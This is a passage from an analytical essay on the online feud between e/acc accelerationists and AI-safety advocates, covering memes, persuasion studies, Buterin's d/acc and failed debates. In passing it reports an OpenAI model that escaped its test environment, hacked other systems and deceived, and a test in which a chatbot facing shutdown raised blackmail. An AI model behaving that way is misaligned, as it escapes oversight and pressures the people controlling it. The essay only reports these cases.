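Nearly 60 people took part in the course in July, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the cost, according to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*. Participants lived for free at Lighthaven, a conference center in Berkeley that rationalists use, and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds each day or leave. The organizers repeatedly told them they didn't have to mention AI, but hoped some would build loyal audiences and later talk about the danger because they had come to believe in it. Andreessen attacked the course a couple of weeks after his own firm finished an eight-week course for content creators.

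The slogan "Plz don't kill us" gives no reason to think that AI will kill anyone, but it doesn't mock anyone, and people can understand it without knowing what e/acc is. Clarke, who would pick the accelerationists if forced to choose, thinks a casual observer would side with Aella. He reasons that powerful inventions have always brought deaths along with their benefits, so people who cheer for speed and ignore the deaths sound callous. This is one writer's impression, though polls in which Americans are more worried than excited about AI give it some support.

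One of the residency's biggest successes was a TikTok by science communicator Avisha NessAiver that got more than 6 million views. It debunked false claims about data centers' water use, so a program that Verdon had called a psychological operation helped rebut a popular criticism of the AI industry. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the residency's videos and never saw one that argued against taking the risk of extinction seriously, though an organizer said such videos would have been welcome.

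Some participants doubted that the approach would reach strangers. One of them, an opera singer, was embarrassed at a San Francisco protest against the AI race, where people carried posters such as "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE." "This makes us very dunkable," she said. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the group, thought the organizers could reach only people who already agreed with them, because they made no moral argument of the kind that moves people on the left or right. Most people who resent AI companies are angry about something other than extinction.

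### Reply to e/acc or ignore it?

Well before anyone ran a residency, effective altruists were arguing about whether to respond to e/acc at all. In a 2023 online discussion, one member said that effective altruists spent far too much time on the movement. The member thought its arguments were unusually bad and probably owed a lot to wishful thinking, and that the people making them had little political or social power. The member still considered it important to engage with other accelerationists.

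Another member had been inclined to agree, but pointed out that the heads of Y Combinator and the software company Notion now identified as e/acc. Ignoring the movement might slow its growth, but it might also let e/acc persuade people who would have decided differently if they had heard a good counterargument.

The claim that e/acc lacked power soon looked wrong, since within months a cabinet secretary was publicly rejecting its ideas. Still, replying might not have helped. Garry Tan and other founders might have adopted the label anyway, and every angry reply made Twitter's algorithm more likely to show a post to more people. The advice to ignore e/acc made the most sense for posts from small accounts. It was much weaker once prominent investors had joined, because their followers would hear the case for e/acc whether or not its critics replied.

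Some critics of e/acc thought that arguments weren't enough. One had listened to Beff Jezos and other supporters in Twitter audio rooms, and complained that they avoided the objection that a tendency of the universe isn't good just because it exists. They argued instead that fighting the universe was pointless. The same critic then attacked the movement's image, saying that it presented itself as brave and masculine but that this fatalism was "weak and cowardly." A psychologist in the discussion agreed that people had to confront e/acc as a movement of "vibes, image, and rhetoric." The criticism of fatalism is fair, but the point about masculinity has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous and could easily put off an onlooker who was open to that criticism.

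### Connor Leahy's manner

The same dispute came up over Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture and later debated Verdon. Some rationalists worried that the fight with e/acc was turning into a culture war and starting to damage their own side's thinking. One critic disliked Leahy's "culture war-esque public persona" and warned that it could harm the cause for years. The critic argued that minor flaws in Yudkowsky's manner in the 2000s had led about a dozen people to devote themselves to hating him, while hardly anyone on the internet mocked Bostrom. A second critic wanted only polished, unflappable people to speak in public. This critic cited the film "Don't Look Up," in which a scientist loses her temper on television and people stop listening, but a third person objected that a film isn't evidence.

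The comparison with Bostrom is weaker than it looks. A paper Bostrom wrote in a calm academic style unsettled bayeslord and helped inspire e/acc. Yudkowsky has also called for much more drastic measures than Bostrom has, so people may dislike him for his proposals rather than his personality.

A defender of Leahy could point out that he got Verdon to debate him. According to Mowshowitz, Verdon had backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, and had turned down the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with an insult. Perhaps Verdon preferred an opponent who fought the way he did, although nobody has shown that this was why he agreed. A blunt speaker can also make a position very clear, and Leahy's was unusually consistent. The critics might reply that getting Verdon to debate achieved little if undecided people came away thinking that both men are cranks. One critic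 proposed that safety advocates publicly correct bad arguments, even those from their own side.

### Does alarm persuade people?

Researchers have tested alarming messages about AI much more than funny ones. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 815 Americans' views on AI before and after they read a packet of articles. Most read neutral explainers. Some versions described AI in human terms and others didn't, but the difference in wording had little or no effect. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks and serious harms to society.

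The Doomsday readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had shifted than if they hadn't. They also lost confidence in safety testing, with a ratio of about 37. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether people might lose control of AI, which is central to the case for existential risk. The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for campaigners who want the government to require tests. Hou and colleagues concluded that substance may matter more than style, but they didn't compare an alarming article with a calm one that made the same points.

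A calm presentation can also raise people's estimates of the risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. The 89 people who answered both surveys raised their average estimate of the risk from 50.5% to 56.9%, with the biggest increase among newcomers:

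| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers are the people a campaigner would most like to reach, but there were only 15 of them, and they had chosen to attend a talk about the book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies." There was no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number afterward. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to support any conclusion.

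Whether a warning about AI persuades people seems to depend on who gives it and whether it describes a real event. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which people rated a message continuously as they listened. In July, participants heard that they should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For August, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Catastrophic risks then seemed much more plausible to the participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident.

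The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Engagious does not report how many people took part. Still, participants in July had supported the six policies presented to them whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants votes for regulation may not need to frighten anyone about extinction.

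The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues for roughly that approach. It says that warnings about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and recommends talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs. This is consistent with the Harvard result, because someone can raise their estimate of the risk after a talk and still do nothing about it.

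Ethics researchers have long also objected to alarm because they think talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, who saw headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. Respondents worried much more about present harms than about extinction, and the doomsday headlines didn't reduce their worry about present harms.

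### Does mockery?

The best evidence on humor comes from outside the AI debate. In *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news*, Droog and Burgers (2024) compared humorous and serious messages in six experiments with 3,139 people. Humor increased agreement by amusing people and making them less angry, but reduced it by making them take the message less seriously and feel less worried. These effects largely cancelled out.

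That is a particular problem for jokes about extinction, which are meant to make people worry. Jokes that mock e/acc have a different purpose, so worry may matter less. But studies disagree about whether humor that disparages politicians changes attitudes at all, according to *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians*. Warning people about such jokes in advance doesn't reliably protect them from the jokes' influence. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* describes an early experiment in which a warning about late-night comedy sometimes made viewers think worse of the candidate it was meant to protect. Verdon's complaint about "memetic warfare" could backfire in the same way.

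A video's view count doesn't show how many viewers believed it or felt tricked by it. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, described one of his about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the idea of blackmail. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the video flopped at first but reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder," based on a detail deep in the research paper.

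No published experiment appears to have tested how undecided people respond to a joke about accelerationists, the shoggoth or "Plz don't kill us" compared with a serious reply. A good test would give people the same argument in a mocking, an alarmed or a calm version, then ask weeks later what they thought of the risk, the speaker and the other camp. Without the question about the other camp, a meme that made the two sides hate each other more could still look successful.

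### Whether the memes accepted two camps

Some of the counter-memes depend more than others on the accelerationists' picture of the debate. The shoggoth doesn't depend on it, and "Plz don't kill us" barely does, since it is a request to whoever is building AI. "Notkilleveryoneism" can include people who want AI soon and also want to survive it, but it also suggests that anyone outside the group doesn't mind if everyone dies.

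People who mocked e/acc accepted the two-camp framing. When they called e/acc EA's evil twin, or answered its macho posturing by calling it cowardly, they agreed that the argument was between two kinds of people and disputed only which kind was worse. Supporters may have enjoyed the mockery, but someone like Emmett Shear, who is close to e/acc on everything except AI, would belong both to the side making the joke and to the side being mocked.

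People who proudly call themselves "doomers" make the insult less hurtful, but they also keep the accelerationists' division of the debate into two camps. One Doom Debates episode is titled "DOOMER vs. BUILDER," which suggests that nobody can be both, although its host is a technology entrepreneur.

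## Attempts to argue without joining a camp

Some people wanted to argue about AI risk without identifying as doomers or accelerationists. They wrote down probabilities for separate claims, proposed a third position, tried to change how their own friends argued, or offered the other side a deal. People in both camps admired several of these ideas, but nobody appears to have measured whether any of them made the debate less hostile.

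### Probabilities instead of labels

In December 2023, Rob Bensinger complained that Twitter discussions of AI risk tended to focus on whether someone was in the "Rightthink Tribe" or the "Wrongthink Tribe." He was fairly sure the discussions would go better if people made concrete claims and attached probabilities to them. As a start, he made a one-image form called "AI views snapshots," with a dozen statements and room to mark a probability for each. People could also mark which answers they thought a reasonable and informed person might give. He encouraged Twitter users to post their own copies, or similar forms, and argue on that basis.

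Many of the statements concern "STEM+ AI," which means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Two imaginary people, Maya and Tom, might answer five of them like this:

| Statement | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| STEM+ AI will exist by 2035 | 90% | 30% |
| If it is built, AIs will be able to disempower humanity within ten years | 70% | 70% |
| If it is built, AIs will actually do so within ten years | 20% | 60% |
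| Governments will generally handle AI risk reasonably | 60% | 10% |
| Never building it would be an unprecedentedly huge tragedy | 90% | 10% |

Multiplying the first and third answers gives the chance that somebody builds STEM+ AI by 2035 and that AIs then disempower humanity within ten years. That chance is 18% for both Maya and Tom. Anyone who calls people with a p(doom) above 5% "doomers" would put them in the same camp.

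Suppose a company announces that it has built STEM+ AI. Maya's estimate rises from 18% to 20%, and Tom's rises from 18% to 60%. They agree about what such an AI could do, so it would be more useful for them to argue about why Tom thinks it probably would do it. Maya trusts governments and badly wants the technology, so she might settle for a law requiring safety tests, while Tom might prefer a ban.

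The form can also show disagreements among e/acc supporters. One statement on it is that the future would go about as well, or better, if AI wiped out humanity and colonized the universe itself. A supporter who wants cures sooner would give that a very low probability, while one who wants successors to humanity might give it a high one.

At least half a dozen people posted their answers on LessWrong, including Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The user who drew the first shoggoth made a web version, and someone else built a spreadsheet for comparing answers. Another member quickly found what seemed to be their biggest disagreement with Tang, who was much more confident that researchers would solve enough of the technical problem in time and that governments would be reasonable. Tang also gave 99% to STEM+ AI existing by 2035 but 1% to its existing by 2100, because Tang expected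 human scientists to improve so much by 2100 that AI would no longer be better than they were. A reader found this "extremely wild." Asking whether Tang was a doomer would not have revealed this expectation.

Readers also found problems with the statements. People had to estimate how likely AI was to disempower humanity within three months of reaching STEM+ level, which combines two separate questions, how fast AI improves and whether it turns on people. The statement about AI replacing humanity was ambiguous. One reader couldn't tell whether the right answer would be 1%, 60% or something else if a future with only AI had a 1% chance of being great, a human future had a 40% chance, and both were otherwise mediocre.

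Marking some answers as "reasonable" could divide people into camps again, in a different form. One respondent thought that fewer than 1,000 people on Earth, and possibly fewer than 100, were reasonable and informed in the relevant sense. None of the dozen statements is about whether companies should slow down, so two people could give identical answers and still want opposite policies.

Morris (2026), in *VET*, tries something similar with public statements about AI, sorting them by valence, effectiveness and trajectory (roughly, whether AI is good or bad, how well it works and where it is heading). Morris uses these dimensions to identify four common narratives: AI Hype, AI Doom, AI Denial and AI Normalcy. Four narratives are better than two camps, though people could easily start using the names as labels for each other.

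### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* (2023) ten days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, and points to a century of rising life expectancy that even the world wars interrupted only briefly. But he also thinks that AI is fundamentally different from other technology and that existential risk is "a big deal." He depicts accelerationists as seeing dangers behind and utopia ahead. He sees the same dangers behind, but several paths ahead, some good and some bad.

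So Buterin is less interested in how fast technology moves than in which technologies move fastest. He named his approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) gave two criteria. People should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to do harm, and technologies that spread power instead of handing it to an elite that decides right and wrong for everyone. A few examples show why he needs both:

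| Technology | Does it favor defense? | Does it spread power? |
|---|---|---|
| Better indoor air filters | Yes, they slow the spread of many diseases | Yes, anyone can install one |
| Worldwide surveillance of laboratories | Yes, if it works | No, whoever runs it becomes very powerful |
| A free AI model that can design viruses | Probably not | Yes |
| A superintelligence under one government's control | Uncertain | No |

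The second example is close to what bayeslord feared from Bostrom's 2019 paper, and the third is close to what safety advocates fear from releasing every model to everyone. Someone using only one of the criteria would have to approve of one of these two examples.

Buterin criticized safety advocates as well as accelerationists. He thought that far too many plans to save the world relied on giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping it would behave well. One example was a proposed multinational consortium with the sole right to build superintelligence. He had run nine polls, one for each of three possible monopolists on each of three platforms, asking whether people would prefer that group to have advanced AI a decade early or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose the delay in all nine. The polls were small and reached people who follow Buterin online, so they are weak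 evidence of public opinion, but they suggest that his audience doesn't simply want AI as soon as possible.

Buterin's criteria are hardest to apply to AI itself. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whichever side uses it first. One LessWrong reader objected that people fixed the problems in his historical examples, such as smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, after living with them for years, whereas they might get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Buterin hopes that people can keep up by working more closely with AI, starting with devices that connect brains to computers. A reader on The Motte, a discussion forum, doubted that such hybrids could stay competitive unless somebody deliberately slowed AI a great deal. If that is right, d/acc depends on the kind of slowdown that e/acc supporters oppose.

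### How the two sides received d/acc

Buterin had shown drafts to people in both camps. His acknowledgments include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sriram Krishnan, then an investor at Andreessen's firm. Mowshowitz thought the essay "presented a promising potential path forward, from a credible messenger." A host at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that grew out of effective altruism, interviewed Buterin about the essay and said he particularly liked it.

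On the other side, *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a post on The Motte sympathetic to e/acc, described d/acc as "the closest to acceptable compromise that I've seen." The writer also liked it for a tactical reason. Although d/acc was meant to end the fight between the camps, it was already drawing "anxious transhumanists" away from the doomers' coalition, which could help e/acc win.

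The start-up investor Entrepreneur First set up a program called "def/acc." Supporters held a one-day summit in November 2024 on subjects from biological defense to longevity, according to the event page for Buterin (2024), *The d/acc Vision*. Two months later, Buterin reported that most of the response had been positive. He listed progress on open-source vaccines, indoor air quality and Community Notes, the feature that lets users of X add corrections to posts. Many of these projects had other backers and would probably have gone ahead anyway, so they are better evidence that d/acc has plenty to support than that it changed anything.

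By 2026 Buterin was applying the same worry about concentrated power to people he admired. Scott Alexander had criticized "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), a strategy that calls on employees who believe their company is recklessly building world-ending technology to quit and warn the public. Alexander wanted to leave room for a "Plan C," in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make their systems safer, and release them only when less careful rivals are about to catch up.

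In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compared this with an openly nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. He wrote that the tone was completely different but that the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing." In both, the good people build dangerous AI first so that the bad people can't. Buterin thinks that AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he instead proposed wider defensive capacity and broader access to open AI models.

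The comparison is useful because it puts a leading writer on AI risk and an accelerationist on the same side of a question about power. But it also seems hasty, because Alexander still supports a global pause, and his intentions would matter a great deal if Plan C did produce a safer system. Buterin gave his whole argument only "medium confidence," which is rare in this debate.

### The "missing quadrant"

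*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts views by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and organizational habit. The paper argues that too few people take both seriously. It criticizes those who focus only on AI's potential and expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, as well as those who focus only on the bottlenecks and want to protect existing institutions from change.

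Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast predicts that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a skeptic replies that clinical trials take years. They think the skeptic is right about the trials but should go on to ask how to make drug testing faster without making it unsafe.

Few people on tech Twitter would expect the chart's groupings, which would probably put Verdon and Yudkowsky close together. Many AI chief executives belong with the people who underrate bottlenecks, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing improvements in AI.

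Neither camp is likely to accept this description. Someone who fears superintelligence may have thought hard about regulation and concluded that it would fail. The axes are also a little loaded. Hardly anyone would admit to not taking something seriously, and the only corner where people take both things seriously is the authors' own position.

This position had become a side of its own before the chart appeared. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, as an alternative to "both utopian and dystopian visions." A rebuttal the next year, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, first attributed the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which is much the same as what accelerationists and doomers say about each other's motives. It then turned to specific flaws in the essay.

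A joint list worked better as a way of talking to opponents. In November 2025, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) set out what two rival groups agreed on, without requiring either to give up its forecasts. One of the groups had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Both agreed that safety can't depend on training alone, and that governments should require transparency and independent audits and prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored.

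The 2026 essay came with a new research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and it is too early to judge its influence. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's response published two weeks later, applied the idea to companies whose approval chains hold back their use of AI. That application is sensible but unrelated to the risk of extinction.

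### Changing how people argue

Other writers tried to change people's behavior rather than their positions. Bristow and colleagues made five recommendations for calming the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. They suggested that institutions give separate teams responsibility for separate concerns, so that people with different priorities don't have to fight over a single agenda. They urged researchers to work with people from the other group, test disputed claims where they can, and speak up when they agree with opponents or disagree with friends. They also recommended giving the public a say, where it makes sense, through processes such as citizens' assemblies.

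The advice about speaking up is the easiest to use on Twitter. Bristow and colleagues call a person who speaks up in this way a "surprising validator." Suppose most e/acc supporters privately favor testing AI models for help with biological weapons, but each thinks the others would be furious to hear it. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as proof. One well-known supporter could break the pattern by publicly favoring the tests, and would be more convincing than Yudkowsky, whose followers already expect him to favor them.

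Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms are one good example of following the advice about testing claims, though there is no sign that the advice prompted them.

Some people reject bridge-building altogether, and others set conditions. Some ethics researchers, for example, want safety researchers to admit first that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real. Bristow and colleagues believe that outright opponents are a minority. Their account is harder to check because they withheld some of their references and the names of people who gave them feedback, to keep attention on the conflict rather than on individuals.

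Under the stricter 2023 LessWrong proposal, safety advocates should correct a bad argument from their own side whenever they would have corrected the same argument made against them. The rule applies even if the conclusion is true, because it concerns whether the reasoning is sound. For instance, a safety advocate should object to the claim that e/acc must be wrong because its founder sells AI hardware, just as they would object if an accelerationist dismissed AI safety because its researchers need grants.

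Someone applied the rule almost at once. They objected to a comment that cited "Don't Look Up" as evidence, but downvoted it only slightly, allowed that its point might be true, and suggested using real cases. Members of that forum enjoy being corrected, whereas on Twitter a person who makes such a correction risks annoying their friends and giving opponents a screenshot to use.

People who worry about AI criticize each other at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, wrote that many of Alexander's arguments were "quite poor" by Alexander's own standards. But Mowshowitz was defending his own view in a disagreement about strategy, which is easier than defending an opponent such as Andreessen from a friend's unfair attack.

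### "Promoting enmity"

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, another forum post, argues that statements encouraging people to see each other as enemies make conflict more likely, and that conflict makes catastrophe more likely because people who expect to be destroyed stop looking for agreements that would benefit everyone. Even a true statement can do this, depending on where and how often someone makes it. Telling an unconnected colleague that two leaders hate each other does much less harm than telling one of the leaders in a prominent social media post.

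The author's public example came from early 2026, when Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The author noticed that none of the top replies questioned whether it was wise to set military leaders against AI developers. The author offered some sample replies, such as saying that a comment "pushes for bad equilibria between people and groups" or that it seems to promote enmity more than it resolves a conflict.

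These replies can backfire. The author warned that a person who answers hostility with threats or more hostility is "tone policing" and makes things worse. Someone who replies gently may face the same accusation, and can answer that they are dampening the tone without threatening anybody. This might work between friends, but it's hard to imagine it working on an angry stranger, and the phrase "bad equilibria" would puzzle most people outside LessWrong.

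Several readers thought the whole approach was mistaken. One argued that a group under attack may be worse off if it doesn't recognize its enemy. Another worried that people who soften the truth to avoid enmity leave governments misinformed. Governments make plans that assume AI companies can cooperate, this reader said, so they need to know if Altman and Amodei can't stand each other. A third said that no compromise is possible with people who are building something likely to destroy humanity.

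The best reply distinguished actions from people. Someone can tell AI researchers that their work is terribly dangerous and must stop without calling them evil. Researchers who hear only that they are evil may stop listening, and their colleagues may stop trying to persuade them. This answers the third reader better than the second, since a fact about two people's relationship can't be rephrased as a fact about their actions. The author asked readers for examples of people calming an argument about AI, but the discussion was mostly about whether the enmity was deserved.

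### Mowshowitz's offer

In his December 2023 post on Beff Jezos, Mowshowitz offered the moderates in e/acc a bargain. He believed that most people using the label held one of its more reasonable positions, and he urged them to state that position, give their reasons, and drop a label they shared with people whose positions he thought much worse. In return, they would get a fair hearing from people who agreed with them about most other technology. He wanted anyone who shared what he took to be Verdon's values to say so openly.

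He reported that an earlier offer of a trade had brought only more personal attacks. His post can't have helped, since it also called the e/acc position "Lawful Stupid," a joke from role-playing games about people who follow a principle to absurd lengths. A moderate who accepted would have given up friends, a joke they enjoyed and the approval of some prominent investors in exchange for the goodwill of someone who had just insulted them.

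If the offer had worked, it could also have increased the share of "e/acc" users who would welcome AI replacing humanity. Suppose 15 of 100 people with "e/acc" in their profiles hold that view, in line with Mowshowitz's rough figure. If 45 of the others dropped the label, the 15 would make up 27% of those who remained. The label would describe its users more accurately, but arguments with them would probably get worse.

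Some supporters stopped using the label over the next few years. Mowshowitz had expected people to switch to a different one within a year, and there is no evidence that his appeal contributed to the change.

### Does a third position become another badge?

D/acc itself looks a lot like a camp label. Its name has a slash, like e/acc, and In The Clouds, which calls itself the first d/acc podcast, introduced the subject partly by explaining how it differs from e/acc. The post on The Motte gave d/acc its own corner of a political compass within weeks of Buterin's essay and invited readers to say where they belonged.

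A name is less likely to create camps when it refers to a test that anyone can apply. The two d/acc criteria sort technologies, so an e/acc supporter and a safety researcher can agree that air filters meet them without joining a camp. Two d/acc supporters can also disagree about whether an open AI model meets them. Buterin seems to have wanted this, since his first essay has a section on whether d/acc is compatible with the reader's existing philosophy. The chart in the "missing quadrant" essay is more likely to create camps because it sorts people and organizations. Buterin's later distinction between large-coalition and small-coalition thinkers has the same weakness.

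### Does refusing a label cost too much attention?

The other objection is that people who won't pick a side will lose the audience to people who will. Rathje and colleagues found that posts that mention opponents tend to spread further on social media, and thousands of strangers can see from a label in a profile where its owner stands. Bensinger's form, by contrast, takes several minutes to fill in and longer to read, and the copy he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum drew no comments.

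Buterin's essay is a counterexample, but he was already famous and was answering a widely debated manifesto. He refused to join either camp and still benefited from the attention their fight attracted. Someone without his reputation could also benefit from existing attention by replying to a popular post with a specific claim. Judging by Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the reply wouldn't need to be hostile.

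How much the lost attention matters depends on the audience someone needs to reach. A campaigner who wants millions of people to call Congress may well need a slogan, but someone trying to reach a few policymakers may not. The handful of people in Tang's exchange on LessWrong included a government minister.

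## Whether hostility displaced discussion of the arguments

The people who refused to join a camp thought the hostility was hindering discussion of the arguments, and it did discourage some people from taking part. But accelerationists and safety advocates still met for long discussions, and when researchers arranged eight weeks of mostly polite argument between skeptical and worried forecasters, the two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

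### How hostility could crowd out discussion

The complaint combines four claims:

1. Hostility makes taking part more costly, because anyone who states a view risks insults and wasted time.
2. People who do take part answer the label on an opponent instead of what the opponent said.
3. Some discussions that would have happened therefore don't.
4. Those discussions would have been useful.

All four need to be true. Someone who gives up on Twitter might have the same discussion on a podcast, in which case little is lost. And if a discussion would have taught nobody anything, its absence doesn't matter much.

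Two years before e/acc existed, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) listed damaged discussion as a separate type of risk, in the same group as unsafe races between AI developers. Critch and Krueger feared that people and institutions would fail to assess and deal with a danger of extinction because they couldn't discuss it properly, and that individuals would lose chances to improve their own judgment by talking to others.

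Critch and Krueger described four ways this could happen. Too many false alarms could teach people to ignore warnings. Views about AI could become tied to political ideology, as views about climate change have. Researchers might keep quiet about information they thought was too dangerous to share. The public might dismiss the subject as science fiction.

Of these, politicization most closely resembles the fight between e/acc and "doomers." An accelerationist could fairly point out that false alarms would be the safety side's fault. Critch and Krueger recommended watching whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying what they think and whether expert and public opinion agree, neither of which can be measured by counting insults on Twitter.

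### The debates Verdon turned down

The clearest examples of discussions that never took place involve Guillaume Verdon and come from one of his critics, Zvi Mowshowitz. By Mowshowitz's account, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to debate Verdon in late 2023. Verdon had earlier been keen to appear on Patel's show, but he refused and accused Patel of a cryptocurrency grift. Patel then offered to stream the debate live without a moderator, in case Verdon was worried about unfair treatment, and Verdon refused again. He had already backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

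Patel's offer fits the crowding-out argument quite well, since he proposed a specific discussion and got an insult. But Verdon may have had another reason for refusing. He could have been busy, because Forbes had just revealed his identity and he was promoting his start-up, or he could have expected to lose. At about the same time, he also agreed to debate Connor Leahy, and traders on a prediction market put the chance of that debate happening at 83%. Perhaps Verdon would have done only one debate that winter anyway, in which case hostility may have affected whom he debated more than whether he debated at all.

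Verdon and Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't debate each other that winter either. Yudkowsky said the obstacle was that he couldn't see what they would debate. One reader replied that a debate would be quite valuable even if the two discovered that they agreed about which actions lead to which outcomes. That seems right, because onlookers would have learned either that the disagreement was about values or that Yudkowsky had been wrong to think it was.

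Mowshowitz thought the general tone had been bad before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and had become much worse in the month afterward. He called the debate "an obnoxious cesspool of vitriol and false binaries" and said that treating everyone outside e/acc as a "doomer" or "decel" made conversation completely impossible. That was an exaggeration, at least in his own case, since he then kept writing about e/acc at great length. But the hostility seems to have made him less willing to engage. After taking detailed notes on one of Verdon's debates, he wrote that he was glad to have done it once and saw no need ever to do it again.

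Other people gave up sooner. A LessWrong member advised everyone to avoid Twitter because the temptation to respond to people like Verdon was too strong. Another, who couldn't stand the site, was grateful for a summary of what people said there. When people like this leave, an argument can become nastier even if nobody behaves differently, because those who remain tolerate abuse or enjoy it.

Both of them said this while discussing AI risk on a forum, so for them the discussion had moved rather than stopped, but they had lost contact with the other side. Bayeslord had said that the e/acc founders didn't want to write long rebuttals on LessWrong, and people who disliked insults didn't want to argue on Twitter. Each group could still have a good discussion on its own.

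### Did Mowshowitz misread Verdon?

Mowshowitz's December 2023 post criticizing Verdon led to a dispute about whether he had understood Verdon's views. One reader thought Mowshowitz showed very little curiosity about them and spent too much time on what Yudkowsky thought they were. The reader quoted the prediction in the 2022 e/acc principles that conscious minds will outcompete "zombie" ones, and took it to show that the accusation that Verdon didn't care about consciousness was false.

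Another reader argued that Verdon's prediction about consciousness was missing from Mowshowitz's summary because personal attacks had irritated everyone so much that too few discussions mentioned it. If so, this is a good example of people answering a label instead of a claim, since the prediction had been in the movement's own principles for well over a year.

But a third reader blamed Verdon for hiding his point under irony and technical-sounding nonsense. The text gives this some support, since it contrasts zombies with "conscious/higher-level forms of intelligence," which could mean minds that have experiences or just more capable minds. Vague writing and hostility probably made each other worse here. A friendlier critic might have asked Verdon what he meant, though clearer writing would have made the question unnecessary.

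The readers then discussed the question, which the crowding-out argument says people stop doing. One complained that neither side had offered evidence about whether consciousness gives a mind an advantage, and suggested that experiments might settle it. Another thought consciousness was an advantage, because evolution had produced conscious people, but doubted that happiness was much of one. On that view, the minds that won might be conscious and still have lives that nobody would want. A third reader thought the first human-level AI probably wouldn't be conscious, which would give someone who wants to preserve consciousness a reason not to hurry. That objection to Verdon is stronger than calling him a Waluigi, because it starts from something he says he values.

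Part of the conversation turned to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. Several readers doubted it. One thought that sufficiently advanced AIs would care about other sentient minds whatever their designers did. Another replied with a thought experiment:

1. Suppose every superintelligent AI automatically cares about sentient beings.
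2. Someone puts one of these AIs in a simulation and asks it to predict, at each moment, what an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would do.
3. A machine outside the simulation carries out each prediction, and the person erases the simulated AI's memory before asking again.

The arrangement would behave like a machine that cares only about paperclips, even though the mind inside it was kind. So a dangerous superintelligent system would be possible even if every superintelligent mind were good. The thought experiment doesn't show that AI companies are likely to build such a system by accident, and the reader asked about that separately.

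All this happened under a post that called e/acc "Lawful Stupid," so a hostile post doesn't always prevent a useful discussion. It helped that people on that forum expect long arguments. But Verdon, the person who could have explained what he meant, didn't take part in the exchange about consciousness.

### Opponents who did meet

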